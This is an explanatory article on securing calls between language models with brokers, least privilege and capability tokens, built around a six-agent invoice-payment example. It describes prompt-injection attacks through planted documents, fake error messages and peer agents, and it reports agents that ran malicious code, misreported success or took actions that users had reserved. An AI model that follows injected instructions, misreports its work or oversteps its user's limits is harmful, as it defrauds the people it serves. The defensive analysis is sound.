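# Isolating and brokering calls between models in multi-model AI systems

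## The parts of a multi-model system and three ways to connect them

A multi-model AI system is a set of language models that each do part of a job and call one another. A company may have one model read incoming documents and another search a database, since the two tasks need different data and a cheaper model may be good enough for one of them. Because the models act on one another's messages, an error or attack that reaches one model can spread to the rest. Engineers limit that spread by isolating the models, so that each can reach only the files, machines and services its own work requires. They also send the calls between models through a broker, a service that checks each call against a set of rules and records it.

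### Models and the programs around them

A language model by itself takes in text and outputs text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task ends. A tool is an ordinary program with a fixed form of input and output; the A2A project, which maintains a protocol for agents, gives a calculator as an example. An agent can call other models as well as tools. An inter-model call is a request from one model or agent to another, and the reply.

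Two other parts, the orchestrator and the broker, are easy to confuse. An orchestrator assigns the work. It may be a language model that breaks a task into steps, or a fixed program that runs the same steps every time. A broker identifies the caller, applies a policy, forwards or refuses the call, and records what happened, but it does not assign work. An orchestrator may send its calls through a broker, which may refuse them.

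Two protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries requests from an AI application to tools and data sources and returns the results. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries work from one agent to another. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A using four objects: a card that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task with an identifier and a state, the messages about the task, and the artifacts the task produces. A2A does not expose the other agent's tools, memory or plan to the calling agent.

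MCP shows how easily one program can become both orchestrator and broker. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), an application called the host opens a separate client for each tool server. The host keeps the full conversation, and no server can see into another. It also coordinates the language model and enforces the security policy. That may suit a desktop application with a single model. In a multi-model system, it puts the rules inside the program that the models steer, so a designer has to find out which host code performs the checks and whether a model's output can change what that code does.

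A protocol message doesn't prove who sent it. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, announced on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request is self-contained and includes its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities. The identity in the blog's example is just a name and version number, so a receiver needs separate proof of the caller, such as a cryptographic credential.

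### An invoice system with six models

Consider a company that pays its suppliers with the help of six models, each running as an agent.

| Model | Work | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Breaks the job into steps and assigns them | The other models |
| Document reader | Extracts supplier, amount and bank account from invoices | Mail from outside the company |
| Database model | Looks up orders, deliveries and supplier records | The purchasing database |
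| Code writer | Writes and runs short programs, for instance to convert an odd file format | A machine on which to run code |
| Reviewer | Compares invoice and order, then approves or rejects | The extracted invoice and the order |
| Payment agent | Sends the money | The company's bank account |

A supplier mails an invoice for 4,200 euros. The planner, the orchestrator here, has the document reader extract the details and the database model find the matching order. If the document reader cannot handle the invoice's format, the code writer converts it. The reviewer compares the figures and approves, and the planner then calls the payment agent. The danger lies in the document reader, which takes in text that anyone can write, and the payment agent, which does things that the company may be unable to undo.

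Each of the six models could call any of the other five, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 directed pairs. Each direction counts separately because permission for one model to call another seldom includes permission for the reverse call. For example, the planner has to call the document reader, but if the document reader could call the planner with new tasks, a stranger's mail could trigger work inside the company.

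### Implicit trust, direct calls and a broker

Under implicit trust, the six models share an internal network, and each accepts any call that arrives over it. The payment agent treats a request from the document reader the same as one from the planner. This is the default arrangement when developers build no checks. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the same weakness in networked computers. They accepted one another's messages on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network.

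With authenticated direct calls, the models still call one another without an intermediary, but each receiver checks the caller first. The check has two parts. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authentication, which verifies who makes a request, from authorization, which grants that party access to something. If a payment agent authenticates the code writer and then does whatever it asks, the check adds little beyond an accurate log entry. So each receiver also needs a list of which callers may make which requests. The invoice system then needs six lists, six pieces of checking code and six logs. To cut off a compromised code writer, an operator must change the other five models' lists or maintain a shared way to revoke its credential.

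In the broker arrangement, each model is linked only to the broker and accepts calls only from it. For six models, six links replace 30 possible paths. In general, *n* models have *n*(*n* − 1) directed pairs and need *n* links, so a system of twelve has 132 pairs and twelve links. This reduces the number of connections and places to check, but somebody still has to decide for each of the 30 pairs in the six-model system whether the call is allowed, and for what purpose. The broker keeps those decisions in one table, which one person can read.

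Avlasov and Hughberg (2026) describe a working version of such a check in *Envoy*, a proxy, which is a program that relays traffic between caller and receiver. They work at Google and Tetrate, which have a commercial interest in Envoy. Their example is an agent that sorts problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. The GitHub server may offer dozens of tools, but the agent needs only a few that read reports. The proxy verifies the agent's credential, opens the message, reads the tool's name, and lets the call through only if the agent may use that tool. Neither the agent nor the server contains any of this logic. The example concerns calls to tools, but a broker can treat calls to other models in the same way.

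Both arrangements that check callers can follow the zero trust approach. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) assume in *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards institute NIST, that an attacker is already inside the network. Being on the internal network therefore gives a caller no extra trust, and access to one resource does not grant access to another. They divide the check between two components, both of which a broker contains: a policy decision point, which rules on the request, and a policy enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection.

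Everything beyond the enforcement point forms an implicit trust zone. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted after passing through security once. If a company makes its staff log in to the invoice system and checks nothing after that, all six models are in such a zone. Rose and colleagues propose shrinking the zone by moving the checkpoint closer to the resource, which here means putting a check in front of every model. A broker provides that check only as long as no model can bypass it.

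### The principles behind the design

The reasons for checking every call and giving each model as few privileges as possible are half a century old. Under least privilege, one of the eight design principles Saltzer and Schroeder set out, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the investigation afterwards. If only the planner may call the payment agent, someone investigating a wrong payment starts with two models instead of six.

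Complete mediation is the principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder drew two consequences that apply directly to brokers: the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A broker that stores the answer "the planner may call the payment agent" must discard it as soon as an operator withdraws the permission.

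They also advised that access rules should list what the system permits and refuse everything else by default. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years. For the invoice system, this means starting with all 30 pairs closed and opening only those that somebody can justify.

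None of this requires a single broker. Six models whose own code checks every call satisfy complete mediation equally well, provided all six checks are correct. Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, counts against a broker. Under this principle, designers should minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on, because it can leak information between users and has to satisfy all of them. A broker that handles all invoices, bank details and approvals is shared machinery of this kind.

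Anderson's report gives the better argument for putting the checks in one place. Its central idea is the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device with a list of what that program may do. The list takes the form of a matrix, with callers down the side, the things they call across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. For calls among the six models the matrix has 36 cells, and without the diagonal it has the familiar 30. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

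- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

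Designers of multi-model systems are most likely to break the middle requirement, by letting the planner bypass the broker to save time. This makes the planner part of the security mechanism, and a language model cannot meet the standard required of such a part.

The report applied the test to a machine of its day, the Honeywell 635 with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always made. The operating system itself could not pass as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

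Small size helps because small errors can go unnoticed. Kubernetes, the open-source system for running programs across a cluster of machines, has a prototype that lets operators state which agents may use which tools. Its rules compare a permitted value with the "name" field of an MCP request, which works for tools. But a request to read a resource, such as a file, identifies the resource by its address in a different field, which the prototype does not yet check. The developers document this gap, but an operator who hasn't read their note could easily assume that a rule for resources works.

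### Why a model cannot guard its own permissions

Telling each model what it may do cannot replace these mechanisms because of prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an invoice could state in small grey type that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has already approved the new account. An ordinary program would store that sentence as data, but a language model receives the invoice and its operator's instructions as one run of text, with no firm internal boundary between the instructions it should follow and the text it should only read.

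If the payment agent's instructions include a rule that it may pay only what the reviewer has approved, that rule is in the same input as the attacker's sentence, and the outcome depends on which one the model follows. The model fails every requirement for a reference monitor because outside text can tamper with it, it may apply the rule on one run and ignore it on the next, and nobody can completely test a network of billions of parameters. The check has to run in ordinary code outside the model, where text in an invoice can't change it.

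Credentials belong outside the model for the same reason. In Avlasov and Hughberg's design, the proxy attaches a delegation token, a short-lived credential that defines what the agent may do on a person's behalf, so the agent never holds it. This prevents a compromised agent from leaking the token. They write that it also removes the risk of misuse, but a manipulated agent can still send a harmful request within the person's permissions, and the proxy will attach the token to it.

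Security engineers call this failure the confused deputy, after an incident described in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler with permission to write in the directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The billing data was lost even though every component had followed its rules. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and no way to state which one it was using.

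The planner in the invoice system is in the same position as the compiler. The document reader is not allowed to call the payment agent. But if it passes the sentence about the new bank account to the planner, and the planner orders the payment, the broker allows the call because the caller is authentic and the call is permitted. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells security software, predicts that agents will produce many such confused deputies. It recommends Hardy's remedy, the capability, which is an unforgeable token that both names a thing and authorizes its holder to use it. Tymshare's compiler would have received one capability for the statistics file and another, from the user, for the debugging output. The user could not have given it a capability to write to the billing file, because he had no authority over that file.

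For invoices, the reviewer's approval could produce a token valid for one amount and one account, and the payment agent's tool would refuse any payment without a matching token. The sentence in grey type has no effect if the system takes the token's account number from the supplier record in the database, but if the reviewer copies the number from the mail, the token authorizes payment to the attacker's account.

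## What happens when models trust each other's calls by default

When models trust each other's calls by default, nobody has to issue credentials to them or maintain lists of permitted callers, and no check delays a call. Suppose one team runs three models that sort, summarize and index the company's own manuals. The models read nothing from outside, and the worst any of them can do is write a bad summary. If one sends another a wrong request, somebody deletes the result and runs the job again. A broker would take more work than that risk justifies.

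The case is stronger still when messages are very frequent. When a model is too large for one machine, engineers split it across several, which exchange data many times while the model produces a single word. The software library PyTorch handles these exchanges without an authorization step "for performance reasons", according to *Security*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, a program that runs language models. The page describes these functions as intended for internal communication only.

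Trusting calls by default is safe only while the models read no outside text, hold no dangerous permissions and belong to one team that knows this. Any of these conditions can change even if the way the models call one another stays the same. If a developer gives the summarizing model web search, or another department adds a model that can send mail, calls that used to be harmless can then carry strangers' text to a program that can act on it. The invoice system never met the conditions, because its document reader takes in mail from anyone and its payment agent moves money.

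### The same command from a user, a document and another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model's response to a harmful command depends on how the command arrives. The command installed a program that gave an attacker remote control of the computer on which the agent ran. They delivered it by three routes:

- The user's own message contained the command.
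- The user asked an ordinary question, and the agent retrieved a document in which the researchers had planted the command.
- One agent retrieved such a document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to a terminal.

The agents had instructions to work "efficiently and securely". Results differ greatly between versions of the paper. An earlier version tested 17 models. The current one tested 18, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used six prompts per model on each route and counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked.

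| Route | Earlier version: vulnerable models | Current version: vulnerable models | Current version: share of all model–prompt pairs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 7 of 17 (41%) | 17 of 18 (94%) | about 74% |
| Retrieved document | 9 of 17 (53%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | about 58% |
| Another agent | 14 of 17 (82%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 82% |

Much of the rise probably comes from the method. Six attempts give a model more chances to fail than one. On the user's route, the earlier version also asked the model to judge whether a text was malicious before acting on it, which strongly hinted that it might be. The last column is the fairest comparison of the routes, and there the peer agent's lead over the user shrinks to about eight points.

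The effect was larger than that average in the most careful models. Llama 4 refused all six prompts from the user and all six from a document, but ran four of the six when another agent sent them. Claude 4 Sonnet ran one from the user, one from a document and four from another agent. Models that had already obeyed the user every time could not show an increase.

Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust, arguing that the models apply a laxer standard to requests from other agents. Their design does not fully isolate trust as the cause, because the request changed along with the sender. In the example they print, the first agent passed on only the command, without the surrounding text that demanded haste and forbade questions. The second agent's instructions also told it that other agents would call it. System designers do not need to know which factor mattered more, because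 in either case the first agent removed signs that might have helped the second recognize an attack. With the most effective prompt, all 18 models ran the command when it came from a peer. The user's task still finished normally each time, so nothing in the output revealed the attack.

Three of the models also faced the attack with a narrower tool, meant only to check whether another machine answered on the network. The attack still worked through the user and document routes, because the models passed the tool an address with a second command attached. It failed through the peer route, because the second agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. But when the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that can also launch other programs, all three models ran the harmful command even on the peer route. Giving agents a narrow tool therefore protects the system only if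 the underlying program can't be used to run other commands.

### Orchestrators that act on false status reports

An attacker can succeed even when no single agent is easy to fool. Besides results, agents send each other status reports, error messages and progress notes, which the orchestrator uses to choose the next step. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks that exploit these messages. In its simplest example, a user asks the system to open a file that contains a fake error message. According to the message, the file can be viewed only by running it as a program. The file agent reports what it found, and the orchestrator, trying to get past the error, gives the file to the agent that executes code.

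They tried such attacks on three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and ran every variant ten times. When the user asked the system to read a malicious web page, it ran the attacker's code in 45 to 64 percent of trials, averaged across models. That range is approximate, because the AutoGen figures for individual models in the same table average somewhat higher. One combination of model and orchestrator ran the code every time. The systems read harmless pages or files successfully in 86 to 100 percent of trials, so in some set-ups the attack was almost as reliable as the ordinary task.

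A model that refuses openly malicious requests is not enough to protect a system. When a user openly asked for the malicious program, systems running on GPT-4o refused 72 percent of the time and never carried out the request. But they ran the same kind of program in 58 to 90 percent of trials, depending on the orchestrator, when it arrived through a web page and a false error.

In some runs, one agent refused to write malicious code or warned about it, and other agents went ahead anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file agent then wrote its own version, with a comment saying that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and put warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. In another AutoGen run, the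 user asked only for a description of a harmless file. After describing it, the system explored the folder, found an attack file and ran it.

Triedman and colleagues also tested data theft on CrewAI, using an attack that told the system to compile a profile of the user and send it out. The attack worked in 3 to 65 percent of trials, depending on the models and the source of the hostile text. Running the system in its own container, an isolated environment on the host, does not prevent this theft, because the container has to hold the data the task requires.

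Triedman and colleagues identify the weakness as Hardy's confused deputy. The file agent has no permission to run programs, but its report influences an orchestrator that can tell another agent to run them. Removing the orchestrator's ability to react to errors would stop the attack, but it would also remove much of the reason for using a language model as the orchestrator. They did not test defences, and they warn that some might block the adaptive behaviour that complex tasks need.

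The experiments used different prompts, tools and models, so their success rates describe particular set-ups. Triedman and colleagues tried three older templates for planting instructions in web pages, and almost none of the attempts worked, whereas Lupinacci and colleagues got 15 of 18 models to follow instructions in a planted document. None of the models is newer than 2025, and a newer model may well resist these prompts more often. But a low success rate is limited reassurance when the attacker can try again. If a system followed the instructions in one poisoned invoice in a hundred, and attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

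### Unchecked messages between the machines that run the models

The same assumption recurs one layer down, in the inference server, the program that loads a model and runs it for callers. When the server spans several machines, they exchange internal messages that even a designer who has carefully restricted calls between models may never examine.

In vLLM, all communication between machines is "insecure by default". Messages travel unencrypted, and the underlying PyTorch functions accept connections from anywhere without checks. Operators must put the machines on an isolated network and use a firewall to block untrusted connections. Even a single machine needs this protection, because PyTorch may open a port that listens on all of its network interfaces. A newer edition of vLLM's *Security* opens with the same warning.

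The firewall matters because some servers let anyone who could reach their port run code on them. *ShadowMQ*, by Oligo Security, a company that sells protection against such flaws, describes servers that received messages through the ZeroMQ messaging library without authenticating the sender. The servers then decoded the messages with pickle, Python's format for storing program objects. Decoding a pickled message can execute code inside it.

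Oligo first found the fault in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then found almost identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied the code from one project to the next, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. The developers who wrote the original could at least assume a closed network, but copying the file does not ensure that the new project runs on one.

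Several projects fixed the fault between October 2024 and June 2025, some by replacing pickle with a safer format. At the time of the report, dated to November 2025 by The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025), Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. Oligo counts vLLM as fixed because a safe engine had become the default, but vLLM's developers left the old engine unfixed, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, an entry in a database of software flaws that appears to cover the same fault. They did so because the old engine was off by default and the affected set-up was uncommon, and they advised anyone still using the old engine to secure the network.

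Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the public internet. Fewer AI systems are exposed than that number suggests, because many other programs use ZeroMQ, and Oligo identifies only some of the ports as belonging to inference servers. Oligo demonstrated the attack on the NVIDIA and Modular servers but does not report that anyone else has attacked a server this way.

Requiring a key does not always keep out callers who lack one. Operators of vLLM can require a key, but from version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0, callers could bypass the check without it. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) traces the flaw, published in June 2026, partly to a web framework that trusted the web server in front of it, which is implicit trust between two components on the same machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.1 out of 10.

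In the invoice system, an open internal port would undo every rule about which model may call which. The code writer runs programs by design. If one of those programs could reach an inference server with the pickle fault, it could take over the server and replace the payment agent's output with its own order. The bank tool would then receive a request from the usual source, although no model had written it.

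### What encryption and authentication stop

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) as a separate category among its ten risks to agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes ASI07 as messages without authentication or protection, which let attackers forge or inject content. OWASP ties the category to forged messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents. Its announcement names an incident for some categories, such as memory poisoning, but not for this one.

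A designer has to divide these attacks into narrower types, because the usual remedies work against only some of them. Encryption hides a message from everyone who lacks the key. A signature, which the sender calculates from the message and a secret key, authenticates the sender and reveals any later change to the message.

| Failure | In the invoice system | Encryption alone | Authentication with signed messages |
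|---|---|---|---|
| Forged sender | A program on the network sends the payment agent an order in the planner's name | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Altered message | A program that relays the order changes the account number | Does not stop a relay that decrypts the message | Stops it, if the signature covers the account number |
| Replay | An attacker records a genuine order and sends it a second time | Does not reliably stop it | Stops it only if each order also carries a value that is valid once |
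| Misleading content | The planner orders a payment to an account that it took from a hostile invoice | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

Forged senders become more likely when agents from several organizations work together. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists spoofing among the main risks in that setting. The ShadowMQ servers had the simplest form of this problem because they did not check who sent a message. NVIDIA's fix added an HMAC, a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret that both sides share. Nobody can produce a valid code without the secret, and the code no longer matches if the message is changed.

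However, a copy of the message still has a correct code, so a copied payment order pays the supplier twice. To prevent this, the sender gives each order a unique value, called a nonce, and the receiver refuses any order whose nonce it has already seen. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, a page by a vendor of such products, lists nonces as a defence, along with signatures and authentication on both sides. Nonces also protect payments when there is no attacker. If the planner gets no answer and sends the same order again, the receiver recognises the nonce and does not make a second transfer.

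Misleading content defeats all of these measures because the message comes from its claimed sender, unaltered, and arrives only once. Both experiments above belong in this row of the table. In the tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, the second agent did receive its command from the first, and in those by Triedman and colleagues, the file agents did send the false errors. Encryption and authentication therefore do not stop the attacks with the best experimental evidence.

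### A poisoned invoice on its way to the bank

The payment for the 4,200-euro invoice can go to the wrong account even if no message is forged. Suppose a criminal has broken into a supplier's mailbox and knows that the company owes this sum. He sends the invoice himself, with his own account number on it. In small grey type, he adds that the finance department has approved the change of bank and that the new details have been checked.

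1. The document reader extracts the right supplier, the right amount and the wrong account. It adds to its report that finance has already checked the bank details.
2. The planner takes this as a report on a finished step. It would otherwise have asked the database model which account the supplier's record contains, but now it asks only for the order.
3. The database model finds a genuine order for 4,200 euros.
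4. The reviewer compares the invoice with the order. The supplier and the amount match, and an order contains no bank account to compare. It approves.
5. The planner sends the amount, the account and the approval to the payment agent, which pays the criminal.

The false sentence gained credibility at each step. It began as text written by a stranger, became a line in the document reader's report, and reached the payment agent as part of an order from the planner, with the reviewer's approval attached. An investigator reading the log afterwards would see that all five models completed their tasks and that the invoice passed review.

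Under implicit trust, the criminal may not need all five steps. The grey text could cause the document reader to call the payment agent directly, and the payment agent would accept the order. A list of permitted callers that includes only the planner blocks this direct call.

A second shortcut to the payment agent goes through the code writer. The criminal sends a file that the document reader cannot open, with a false error message that someone must run it, and the planner passes the file to the code writer for conversion. The code writer then runs the criminal's program inside the company's network, where the program can send the payment agent an order in the planner's name. Authentication stops that order unless the program can find the planner's credential on the machine or break into the server that runs the planner.

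All of these checks together still leave the five-step route open, because the planner is allowed to order payments and really does order this one. The company can block the route at the second step by having ordinary code look up the supplier's account for every invoice, so that no report from the document reader can mark the check as done. An approval token that carries the account number from the supplier's record would block it at the last step. Both fixes fail if the document reader is allowed to update that record, because the criminal's next invoice would then include an instruction to update it first.

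## Deciding which model may call which

The criminal's invoice reached the bank because the planner could order a payment itself. A designer can remove that permission, and has a similar choice for each of the 30 pairs of models in the invoice system. The resulting table of permitted calls is the call map, which the broker enforces. To draw it, the designer lists the models, marks which ones read untrusted text and which can do lasting harm, groups them into trust zones, and permits only the calls that the work needs.

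### Listing and marking the models

The list has to include every program that can send a call, even a test agent left running by mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to the news site TechInformed, the document recommends that operators keep a trusted registry of agents and deny access to any agent or key missing from it.

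For the marks, a designer can use Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which concerns whether an agent can process untrustworthy input, whether it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and whether it can change something or communicate with the outside. Stealing data through prompt injection takes all three properties, because the attacker has to get hostile text in, reach data worth taking and send it out. Meta therefore advises that an agent have no more than two of them within a session unless it is supervised, for instance by a person who approves its actions.

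Meta's examples are all single agents. In a multi-model system, an agent without access to the bank may still call one that has it. *SoK* (2026), a study of multi-agent security, points out that risk depends on the authority a model can reach through others. The designer first marks each model's own tools, then repeats the marking after choosing which calls to allow. The table includes both sets of marks.

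| Model | Text from outside | Private data | Lasting change | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Reads suppliers' mail | None | None | Public |
| Code writer | Opens suppliers' files | Through the database model | Through the programs it runs | Public |
| Planner | In the reader's replies | Through the database model | Through the reviewer | Internal |
| Database model | In requests and supplier records | Directly | None, with read-only access | Internal |
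| Reviewer | In the extracted invoice | Through the database model | Through the payment agent | Internal |
| Payment agent | In the payment order | The company's bank account | Directly | Privileged |

If calls between models are counted, the code writer, planner, reviewer and payment agent have all three properties. Dividing the work among six models doesn't remove the danger, since the company still has to read strangers' mail, consult its records and send money. But it lets the designer choose where to put supervision, and the best place is directly before the payment. The code writer needs separate treatment. If its programs run on a machine that has no outside connection and starts afresh for each job, they can't make lasting changes.

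The last column groups the models into trust zones by risk, using the three tiers proposed in AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*: public, internal operational and privileged. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) instead defines a trust zone as a region whose members share identities, the meaning of policies, a logging format and assumptions about enforcement. That definition suits boundaries between companies, but it would put the whole invoice system in one zone.

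### Seven calls out of thirty

The designer starts with all 30 pairs closed and opens a pair only if some work would stop without it. Seven pairs meet that condition.

| Caller | May call | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Document reader, database model, code writer, reviewer | Assign the steps of the job |
| Code writer | Database model | Look up the company's product codes while converting a file |
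| Reviewer | Database model, payment agent | Fetch the order, then order the payment |
| Document reader, database model, payment agent | Nobody | |

The reviewer now issues the payment order, so the planner can no longer skip the review. The reviewer also fetches the purchase order itself instead of relying on the planner's copy. In the same call, it can fetch the supplier's account number, which was missing from the comparison when the criminal's invoice passed.

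The call from the code writer to the database model is the hardest to justify, because the code writer opens strangers' files and the database contains data worth stealing. The designer should either limit this call to product codes or remove it and have the planner send the codes with the task. Removing it would leave six calls.

Some of the 23 closed calls would be convenient. For example, the database model may need to ask the planner which of two orders it means. It can put the question in its reply, and the planner can then make a new call. This takes one more exchange, but it prevents text in the database from triggering work elsewhere in the system.

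Even when one model is allowed to call another, those calls need limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* requires that each request identify its caller and intended recipient, that each handoff narrow the permission it passes on, that the receiver apply its own policy before accepting the task, and that investigators be able to link the records of successive calls. The reviewer's permission to call the payment agent would thus cover paying one approved invoice but not raising the payment limit.

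### Replies carry influence back

The document reader may not call any other model, but the planner reads its replies and acts on them. Each of the seven permitted calls carries a request one way and a reply the other, which makes 14 direct routes for messages. Text can travel along these routes, through other models if necessary, from any of the six models to any other, so influence remains possible in all 30 sender-receiver pairs. A sentence in an invoice takes three messages to reach the payment agent: the reader's reply to the planner, the planner's request to the reviewer, and the reviewer's payment order.

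Attackers can use these routes without breaking into them. In tests reported in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), prompt injection through messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time. Filters on outside text missed it because they don't inspect internal messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how a compromised agent with few permissions spreads an attack to agents above or alongside it through its ordinary replies, which carry the attacker's instructions.

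Private data also spreads along these routes, even without an attacker. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) finds that each added agent is another party a confidential value can reach. However, the number of connections predicts leaks poorly. With the same connections, changing only the software framework altered leakage by a factor of roughly 100.

A fixed form for replies reduces the influence. If the document reader can return only a supplier name, an amount and an account number, it cannot pass on the claim that finance has already checked the bank details. But the criminal's account number still fits the form, so something else has to check it.

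### What gets lost on the way down

Requests can lose restrictions as models pass them on. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks, with no attacker involved. In each task, the user had reserved certain actions. One task was to prepare a batch of supplier payments but issue none before the user approved, although the tool for issuing them was available.

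Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, networks of equal agents in 0.7 percent, and hierarchies with a supervisor in 11.7 percent. The hierarchies also completed more tasks, 97.1 percent compared with about 86 percent. As they grew from one level of supervisors to three, reserved actions rose from 2.7 to 19.8 percent of tasks. In more than 70 percent of the cases where the user's restriction was lost, the supervisor left it out at the first handoff, when restating the task. Deeper hierarchies mainly added agents that could act on an instruction already missing the restriction. They also had more agents and more access to tools, so depth may not be the only cause of the increase.

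A strong supervisor model did not prevent this. Hierarchies that used only GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 1.0 percent of tasks, but those with Sol as supervisor and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano as workers did so in 24.9 percent. Companies often choose this mixture to save money. The invoice system's planner restates tasks in the same way. Xu and colleagues had more success with a separate component that compared each tool call with the user's original request. It reduced reserved actions in every combination of models they tried and changed task completion by at most 4.5 points.

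A designer who gives each model only part of a task also hides the whole task from it. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had a malicious user request harmful tasks from GPT-4o agents in several arrangements. In a star, a central agent instructs specialists. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, and in a mesh, all agents communicate as equals.

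| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% |

Hagag and colleagues suggest that a specialist in the star receives only a harmless click, whereas each agent in the mesh receives the goal and can refuse. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks across the role divisions they tested, and none of the coding tasks. They did not test prompt injection, so the ranking may not hold for poisoned invoices. But the invoice map is mostly a star, and the reviewer can detect fraud only if it receives the invoice, the order and the supplier's record together.

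### Separating messages, approvals and actions

A call map records who may send a request, but a payment also depends on who may approve it and who can carry it out. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, describe a system with three separate graphs:

- The communication graph contains the routes by which agents can deliver messages to one another.
- The authorization graph lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers who can approve it together.
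- The execution graph contains the agents that can request the action from a tool, and records whether the tool checks the approval before acting.

In the invoice system, the communication graph contains the 14 message routes. Only the reviewer can sign approvals, and only the payment agent can request a transfer from the bank tool. An agent that passes on a signed approval doesn't gain the right to sign one.

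The approval is a set of signatures tied to one action, one object and a period of validity. Ordinary code in the tool accepts it if those details match the request, the approval is still fresh, and the signers include a qualified group. Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of such a rule by its authority cut, the smallest set of signers whose compromise yields a valid approval of a false claim. If *Q* stands for any group that may approve action *x*, the cut is

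κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|.

An attacker must compromise one signer when the rule requires only one, and two when it requires either two named signers or any two of three. Suppose the attacker has a 10 percent chance of compromising each signer, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds with probability 10 percent against a single signer and 0.1² = 1 percent against two named signers. Against any two of three, the probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent, because the attacker can choose among three pairs. However, the two-of-three rule lets payments continue when one signer is unavailable.

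The cut is valid only if different parties control the keys and no uncompromised signer approves an unsupported false claim. Language models may well break the second condition. In the poisoned invoice case, the reviewer approved the wrong account because it read doctored data, even though nobody had stolen its key. A second model that reads the same data may make the same mistake, and the cut of two then offers little protection. The second signer should use different evidence, like an employee who phones the supplier on a number already on file.

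### Experiments on routes, relays and a tool gate

Zhu and colleagues tested these boundaries with pairs of tasks. In each pair, a model received a claim, such as that someone had approved an expense, which was true in one task and false in the other. The visible text was the same in both, so the model could not distinguish the tasks. It could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, but not all four in every test.

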